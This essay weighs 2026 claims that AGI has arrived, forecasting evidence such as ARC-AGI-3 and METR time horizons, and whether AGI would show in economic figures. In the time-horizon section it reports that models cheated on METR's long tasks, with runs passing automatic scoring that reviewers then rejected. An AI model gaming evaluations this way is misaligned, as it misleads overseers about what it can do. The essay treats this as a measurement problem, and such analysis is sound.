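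The Next Web attributes to Brockman a definition of AGI as "systems generally smarter than humans" and says it comes from OpenAI's charter, but the charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "smarter than humans" can't be measured without specifying which humans, at which tasks, and with what tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted the claim that AGI had arrived. He was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

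### What the AGI Society checked

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, published its assessment on 10 September. Since neither Huang nor Brockman had named a test, the society compared what Astra had demonstrated with tests that researchers had proposed. Its first finding was that none of the many proposed tests is generally accepted.

The proposed tests vary widely. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Nilsson's employment test measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do. Some tests use puzzles in unfamiliar computer worlds, and others, such as Wozniak's coffee test, require a robot.

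Astra had strong results in mathematics, computer use and several other areas, and had nearly finished ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, on one of two test setups. ARC Prize, the organisation behind those puzzles, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Nobody had directly tested Astra on many of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as criteria for AGI. For Turing's imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

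Evidence from an earlier model may not carry over to its successor. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 passed for human about twice as often with a persona as without one. If an instruction can change one model's results that much, a new round of training could easily change the next model's as much. Astra would probably pass with suitable instructions, but someone would need to run the games to check.

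A proof that OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims raises the same difficulty. A more capable internal model found the proof, which concerns the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society therefore counts the discovery as evidence of what OpenAI can build, and warns against crediting it to Astra. Readers could easily have taken the proof as evidence for the AGI claims, but if one model finds proofs, another passes for human and a third runs a business, it doesn't follow that any of them can do all three.

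### Marcus and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". The criticism was fair because Huang had given nobody anything to check, although his financial interest doesn't make him wrong.

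Marcus pointed to a ten-task test that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet about AI's abilities at the end of 2027. An AI has to follow the plot of a new film, understand a new novel and learn an unfamiliar video game within hours. It has to write accurate short biographies, legal briefs without invented cases, and more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. It also has to translate written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three tasks are to write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays that could win an Oscar, and to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

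Forrester objects that Marcus helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, then switched to a test that in places looks more like a test of superintelligence. The pass mark supports this complaint, because a system that did everything except the three prize-level tasks would score seven and fail. To pass, a system must do at least one thing that very few people have ever done. A well-educated adult, which is the standard in the Hendrycks definition, would fail badly.

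The test is still useful if people read it as Marcus and Brundage worded it, with a pass counting as strong evidence of AGI. Marcus could therefore fairly say that nobody had shown Astra to be an AGI through this test, but a score below eight would not prove that it wasn't.

### The contract that had a procedure

The closest thing to an official procedure for recognising AGI was a clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so someone would eventually have to decide when AGI had arrived.

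Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, the revenue sharing between the two companies and, unless 2030 came first, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore had good reasons to declare AGI early, which is presumably why the contract left the decision to outsiders.

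Even so, the procedure started only if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, so the panel would never have examined a Google model or an OpenAI model that the company preferred not to disclose. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the test they would use.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, but Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applied. Brockman removed most of the doubt in September, when a reporter asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to Siegler, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

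If he had said "we're there" in March, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether this counted as a declaration of AGI, and a panel might have had to examine the model. By September he could say it without either consequence, so such announcements are now weaker evidence that AGI has arrived.

### Did anyone overlook these systems?

The claims about Astra drew wide attention and specific objections, rather than the silence or confusion that would be expected if people failed to notice general intelligence when it has no human form. Huang's post had more than 10 million views by the following morning, according to The Next Web. Fox Business (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*) and *Fortune* (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*) both covered it. The people who rejected the claim knew which model it was about, and many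 cited its test results.

The objections had little to do with the system's shape. Walsh expected to find simple tasks it couldn't do, Rebecca Johnson wanted a measurable definition, and Marcus asked for evidence. Some critics of Chen and colleagues did raise the lack of a body, but they wanted a system that acts in the world and learns from the results, without requiring it to have a human shape.

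If the sceptics are wrong and one of these models is an AGI, the recognition delay has already begun, but disagreement about definitions and evidence is causing it. Even the people who think AGI has arrived disagree about when. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put it in 2023 or earlier, Gordon in February 2026 and Brockman around September 2026. This looks much more like Irving's drive into the Highlands than a failure to notice AGI because it has no human form.

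The record contains only systems that somebody made claims about, so we can't use it to determine whether a company has a better model that it has never mentioned. But the popular argument is usually about chatbots that nobody has overlooked, since hundreds of millions of people already use them.

### Questions to ask about the next claim

1. What does the speaker mean by AGI, and did they say so before they saw the results? A definition chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any model.
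2. Is all the evidence about one system? Check the version, the tools it used and whether the public can use the same one.
3. What can't it do? Look for ordinary tasks that most people manage, and check that the reported failures are recent.
4. Which parts of the definition has nobody tested? These count as unknown, which is different from a pass or a fail.
5. Has anyone outside the company repeated the important results?
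6. What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim? A financial interest is a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but it can't show that the claim is false.
7. What result would change the critics' minds? If they won't name one, or name a harder one each time a model succeeds, their doubts tell us little about the model.

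## Capability evidence for an early or late date

Forecasters who think AGI has not arrived still have to estimate how far away it is. They look at test results, at how much AI research AI systems now do themselves, and at how earlier forecasts turned out. Hardly any of this evidence involves robots, so forecasters who rely on it are not waiting for a human-shaped machine. They find it hard to decide how much each new result should change their estimated date.

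### How a result should change a forecast

A forecaster begins with a prior, the probability she gave before seeing the new result. She then estimates how likely that result would be if AGI were near, and how likely it would be if AGI were far off. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by it:

new odds = old odds × P(result if near) / P(result if far)

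In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that AGI will exist by the end of 2030. A model then solves a new set of puzzles. She thinks this had an 80% chance of happening by now if AGI will exist by that date and a 40% chance if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her odds become 6 to 7 and her probability rises to 46%.

A week later the same model solves a second set of puzzles that tests the same skill. After the first success, the second was very likely either way, say 95% if AGI is near and 90% if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, so her probability rises to 47.5%. Doubling her odds again would have raised it to 63%, but would have counted the same evidence twice.

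The ratio also depends on what she expected. If she was sure that the puzzles would be solved this year whether or not AGI was near, she learns nothing when they are. A year of ordinary progress can also be evidence for a later date, as in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Redwood, an AI safety group, accepted that steady progress in 2025 was a reason to trust the existing trend, which would raise the chance of fully automated AI research by 2033. But it gave more weight to the absence of the unusually fast progress that it had thought quite plausible for 2025.

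### Puzzle games and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a different one.

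The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In September the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. OpenAI, which had seen a similar effect with its older GPT-5.6 Sol, says it trains and sells its models with their reasoning preserved. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone, and it now reports both scores.

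The reasoning effort setting affected the scores of OpenAI's model much more on the standard setup, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than on the adapted setup, where they never fell below 96.7%. Anyone who compares two models without checking the setup and effort setting could mistake a change in software for a gain in ability.

An employer would use the model with its memory intact, so the higher score better reflects what the whole system can do. The lower score shows how much the system depends on memory features that its developer added. Even the lower score is far above the March level, so the adapted setup accounts for only part of the rise.

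GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC Prize's games is stronger evidence because it surprised the people who designed the test. ARC Prize had expected that a model might finish the games but would need far more trial and error than a person. Compared with the median person in ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

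A perfect score still doesn't mean that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize said at launch that such a score would not be proof, and the games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and definite goals. Developers also work hard on any well-known test that their models fail, so models might have solved this one in 2026 even if AGI were decades away. High scores on the earlier ARC puzzles add little further evidence, because the same group designed those puzzles to test for related weaknesses.

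### Time horizons

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. On that curve, the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t* is

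P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes these values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
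| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

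The models' ranking depends on the success rate used to measure their time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Huxiu's time horizons for GPT-6 Astra match those listed for Opus 4.6. METR had published no horizon for Astra by early October, so Huxiu probably attributed the older model's results to it.

By METR's current fit, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, a roughly sevenfold increase each year. This trend is the best-known evidence for an early date, but it can't be converted directly into a date because nobody knows what horizon an AGI would have. If the trend continues from Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around June 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) around September 2028. If AGI required a working year at 80% reliability, the date would move to the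 middle of 2029. AI Futures Project, whose forecasts once relied on this measure, doubts that any finite horizon corresponds even to full automation of coding.

The measurements have also become less reliable as models have improved. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR calls results above that length unreliable. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview covers nearly a year of progress at the current doubling rate. Cheating is another problem. On METR's tasks of over eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR measured a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of these figures.

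METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day's work in any job. The eight hours are how long the work would take a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

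### AI systems that do AI research

A gain in AI's ability to do AI research could make all later gains come sooner. If that happens, forecasts based on past trends would put the date too late.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, such as the amount of code researchers write.

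EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November figures. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers presumably give the agents tasks they think the agents can manage, so these percentages don't show what share of all research AI could do.

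Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this and other measures so that outsiders can follow what happens inside AI companies. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work") describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. It rated none of the work fully autonomous.

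The grades may be biased because Claude was grading its own work. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend. But the trend may also exaggerate the progress, because if much of the work was just short of "AI-led" in February, a small improvement could have moved a quarter of it into that category.

An outside assessment is therefore more useful. After its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in the underlying data, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but the figure was 1.4 when METR included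 models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

Readers can't check most of this evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

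The results on judging research are much weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, scored below chance.

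### A forecasting model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, combines evidence of this kind in a computer model. The model's first milestone, the "automated coder", is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

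Until August the model relied on METR's time horizons. The group then added two inputs, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", which is how much faster AI makes software engineers. It trusts coding uplift most and published a simple version of the calculation. If AI makes engineers twice as fast, the uplift is 2 and the gain is 1. The gain then doubles at regular intervals until the uplift reaches the level of an automated coder.

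Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on these guesses:

| Changed input | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
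| Present uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo found it striking that all three inputs gave much the same date. This agreement is some reassurance, but he chose the values for all three himself, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. Treating the results as three independent forecasts would be double counting.

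The AI Futures Project revised its dates repeatedly during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier.

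METR's report on Anthropic caused a much larger change. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. All of them came to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. By contrast, the figures LEAP's experts gave in the spring imply a median date of about 2057 for their panel to agree that AGI exists.

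Less than three months before this revision, even the group's most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The model may have been wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. If METR were five times as likely to report such a figure when it was true as when it was false (an invented ratio), a forecaster who fully trusted the 4% would raise it to only about 17%. She has good reason to trust the model less, since its makers had already found large weaknesses in it. But if she uses METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and keeps its guess of 80%, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only about 1.3.

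Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several simpler methods, most of which point to between early 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so they may share the same errors.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 of the 15 between them. The miss is therefore less dramatic than it sounds, but progress that the median expert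 expected to take five years still took only weeks.

In the spring of 2026 the same panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed. At a doubling time of 129 days, 1.5 hours would have become about 6 by the end of December. The experts' forecast may still be close to METR's final figure for the year, because METR had added no newer model by October, but that would reflect the shortage of long tasks more than the pace of AI.

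LEAP's experts also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. This happened in 2026, when an internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof. The event alone doesn't show that 60% was a bad forecast. Its timing is stronger evidence, because spreading the 60% evenly over the period would give at most about a 6% chance of a solution by the end of 2026.

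*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the speed of AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would combine its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

Predictions that AI would soon replace people in particular jobs have been much less accurate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than radiologists did. Software became good at detecting many conditions, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also examine patients, advise other doctors and deal with unusual scans. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road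 the following year. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they arrived years later than their makers promised and in much smaller numbers.

These errors partly come from treating success at a task as success at a job. A car that handles 99% of situations makes an impressive demonstration but would be dangerous as a taxi. A forecaster who has learned from both records should expect AI to pass the next benchmark sooner than experts predict, but should also expect a long delay before a system can do all the work the benchmark stands for. That delay matters more for strict definitions of AGI, which require a system to do nearly every task in nearly every occupation.

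### The technical case for a late date

A person can accept all the test results and still expect AGI after 2040. On this view, models do separate tasks well but lack some of the abilities a whole job requires. An employee learns from last month's mistakes, can work for weeks without someone checking every step, and can often recognise good work when there is no test for it. If current methods cannot produce these abilities, better scores on short, well-defined tasks will not bring AGI much closer.

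Results from the second half of 2026 have weakened the claim that models can't learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people, which a sceptic in March would probably not have predicted. But each game was short, and the model did not carry its discoveries over to the next. The results therefore leave open the narrower claim that models cannot accumulate experience over months, as a person does in a new job. A good test would be to put an agent in one job for three months and see whether what it learned in the first month improved its work in the third.

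Reliability is a weakness of current systems, but it may not delay AGI for long. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. If METR's curve for Mythos Preview holds at higher success rates, its time horizon is about 27 minutes at 95% reliability and less than 4 minutes at 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If they also double every 129 days, the 95% horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027 and the 99% horizon around October 2028. Reliability alone therefore supports a date after 2040 only if that trend does not continue.

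OpenAI's figures suggest that the trend continued through October. The odds of success on its two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and at that pace the success rate would be about 87% by December 2027. This projection uses only two measurements, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The last few percent can also take much longer than the trend suggests, as with driverless cars, because the remaining failures come from rare situations that developers have little data about.

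The best argument for a late date is that computers can't check the results of many tasks. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but it can't mark a research plan or management advice. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, but only a third to half as long on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. A model with a horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks would thus have a horizon of about six working weeks on easy-to-check software tasks, but only four to six hours on typical tasks inside an AI company.

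Redwood had expected the first gap to be about 4 times rather than 20, so models were more uneven than a close observer had thought. The proposal-judging results fit this pattern. So do the preliminary tests of research judgement by P-Zero Research that the AI Futures Project cites, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on questions with checkable answers. OpenAI's figures fit less well, because its agents did worst at writing the code that runs finished models. A computer can test much of that code, so difficulty in checking can't be the only thing holding the agents back.

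For an early date, models need to be good enough at AI research to find methods for the tasks they still do badly. Much of that research is easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a change makes a program faster or a model more accurate. If progress depends mainly on running more such experiments, today's agents could help overcome their own weaknesses within a few years. If it depends mainly on choosing which questions to pursue, the speed-up will level off as long as people still have to choose them. METR's estimate covers improvement on well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show which is the case. A clear rise in models' ability to judge research proposals would be much stronger evidence for an early date than another perfect score on a set of puzzles.

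## Whether AGI would show in the economy

Many people expect AGI to change the economy sharply, so they doubt it could arrive unnoticed. In their view, even someone who had never seen the system would see its effect in the unemployment figures, whatever form the system took. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI could do most paid work.
2. Firms would put it to use quickly.
3. The effects would appear in figures for output, wages and employment.
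4. No such effects have appeared.
5. So there is no AGI.

### How much paid work AGI would cover

On one reading of OpenAI's charter, a system is AGI only if it actually outperforms people across most of the economy, so by definition AGI could not exist without showing in the economy. Most other definitions cover only non-physical tasks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, called leaving out physical work "a pretty major concession" in his interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He guessed that work people could do from home makes up 10 to 20% of the economy.

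That guess is probably low. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AGI limited to desk work could leave more than half of paid work to people, whether measured by jobs or by wages.

Many of the other jobs also include some desk work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Software that wrote up nurses' records might save each of them an hour a day without replacing any of them.

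### Why adoption could take decades

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew that they had succeeded when it exploded, and it helped to end a war within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such moment of success with AGI, because they think no particular level of ability has special significance. They also don't expect such quick effects, because a capable system changes the economy only after firms have built products around it, trained their staff and reorganised their work. In their view, if a company declared tomorrow that it had AGI, other businesses would have no reason to change their plans.

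They expect this process to take decades, as it did for electricity and computing. Thomas Edison opened New York's first central power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and did not reach half until about 1920. The first factories to electrify often replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, though this often meant putting up a new building. Factory productivity grew quickly in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's station opened.

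Computers took years to show up clearly in productivity figures. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by about 1.5% a year since 1973. Between 1995 and 2004 it grew by nearly 3% a year, and economists credit computers with a good part of the increase. The 1987 figures were therefore a poor guide to how useful computers were. Measured productivity can even fall when firms first adopt a technology, because the hours their staff spend retraining count as work but produce no extra output at the time.

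AI may spread faster than electricity did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. But organisations may take longer to adopt it than individuals, because reorganising a hospital around a chatbot is much harder than trying one at home.

A better reason to expect faster adoption is that AGI could do much of the reorganising itself. Factory owners in 1900 lacked people who knew how to design an electric factory, but a system that could do nearly all cognitive work could redesign a firm and train its staff. Patel compares AGI to a skilled immigrant, who finds work or starts a company without anyone planning their place in the economy.

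Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people may not give the system permission, which is a good answer for some kinds of work. An AI can't replace a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people should not and will not allow that. Price could be another obstacle. LEAP's definition allows an AGI to cost five times as much as human staff, and few firms would replace their staff at that price. The second premise is therefore plausible for a cheap AGI doing work that the law lets anyone do, but doubtful for the economy as a whole.

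### Growth of 2% or 20%

Karpathy thinks that even widespread automation might not raise the growth rate. He told Patel that he had looked for signs of AI in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what an economy produces) and found none, and that he could not find signs of computers or mobile phones either. The first iPhone had no App Store, and people found uses for it so gradually that growth stayed at about 2% a year. He expects AI to leave that trend unchanged too.

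Growth might have slowed without computers, so a steady growth rate doesn't mean that they contributed nothing. AI could likewise account for most of the next decade's growth while the rate stayed at 2%, which makes Karpathy's view hard to test. The productivity boom that began in 1995 also suggests that computers were easier to find in the statistics than he says, though the boom took decades to arrive and later faded.

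Patel expects much faster growth, perhaps 20% a year, because AGI would be a new supply of workers and not just a better tool. In standard growth models, each additional machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same, just as a second laptop helps an accountant less than the first. If machines can do all the work, adding machines also adds workers, so this limit disappears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year and loses $5 of its value to wear. If the owners reinvest 30% of the output, they add $15 of new machines, and the stock grows from $100 to $110. The economy grows by 10% a year as long as those conditions last. If the machines also do research that makes later machines more productive, growth keeps speeding up.

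Patel cited places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had decades of growth above 10%, as precedents. He also cited the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year without one decisive invention. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are weaker precedents because they were catching up with technology that existed elsewhere. Karpathy replied that computing had always been a form of labour. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, and growth did not jump when machines replaced them. He also doubted that a complete human mind in a box would suddenly arrive, and expected systems that do some things and fail at others.

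Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's forecast partly denies the premise that AGI exists. The objection seems right, because Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and a system that fails at some of those tasks doesn't meet that definition. His forecast is therefore more convincing for the years before AGI than for the years after it.

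### The tasks that remain

Much of the disagreement about growth is over how much the tasks AI can't do would limit output. Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work. AI learns to do 80 of those hours at no cost, and people still have to do the other 20. If all the staff can move to the remaining tasks, the firm can make five times as much as before, but no more, even if the AI becomes a thousand times faster at its share. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level.

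This example assumes that every product needs the tasks in fixed proportions. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied a more flexible version, in which more of one task can partly make up for less of another. They also found that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can limit growth. The table uses the simple formula to show how much average annual growth would rise for different shares of work and adoption times.

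| Share of work AI takes over | Maximum output | Over 5 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 4.6% a year | 1.1% a year | 0.6% a year |
| 46% | 1.85 times | 13% a year | 3.1% a year | 1.6% a year |
| 80% | 5 times | 38% a year | 8.4% a year | 4.1% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 151% a year | 26% a year | 12% a year |

The 20% row uses the top of Karpathy's guess for work that people can do from home, and the 46% row uses Dingel and Neiman's share of wages. An AGI limited to desk work that spread as slowly as electricity would add about 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points to annual growth, and economists could argue about that increase for years. If it spread in five years, the effect would be obvious. These figures are upper limits, because an accountant who loses a job can't immediately become a good electrician.

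The remaining tasks might not stay out of reach, however, because a system that could do all desk work could also design better robots, which would move the economy towards the bottom row. Forecasts of rapid growth generally depend on this happening soon, but specialists disagree widely about the timing. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two of the group's researchers gave median dates for milestones such as sustained growth above 5% a year, and one researcher's dates were two to three times as far away as the other's.

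High wages in an occupation could also mislead people into thinking that AI is bad at most of its tasks. Patel suggests that when AI does 99% of a job, the pay of the people who do the last 1% may rise, because everything else has to wait for them. Their pay would then fall suddenly once AI could do that part too.

### What the economic figures show

The premise that no effects have appeared was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now. Even before the AI agents of 2026, survey results on AI use at work depended heavily on who was asked. In mid-2025, about 9% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. That autumn, 45% of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 10% used it every day. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve an email would count as a user in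 Gallup's survey, while their employer might answer no to the Census Bureau.

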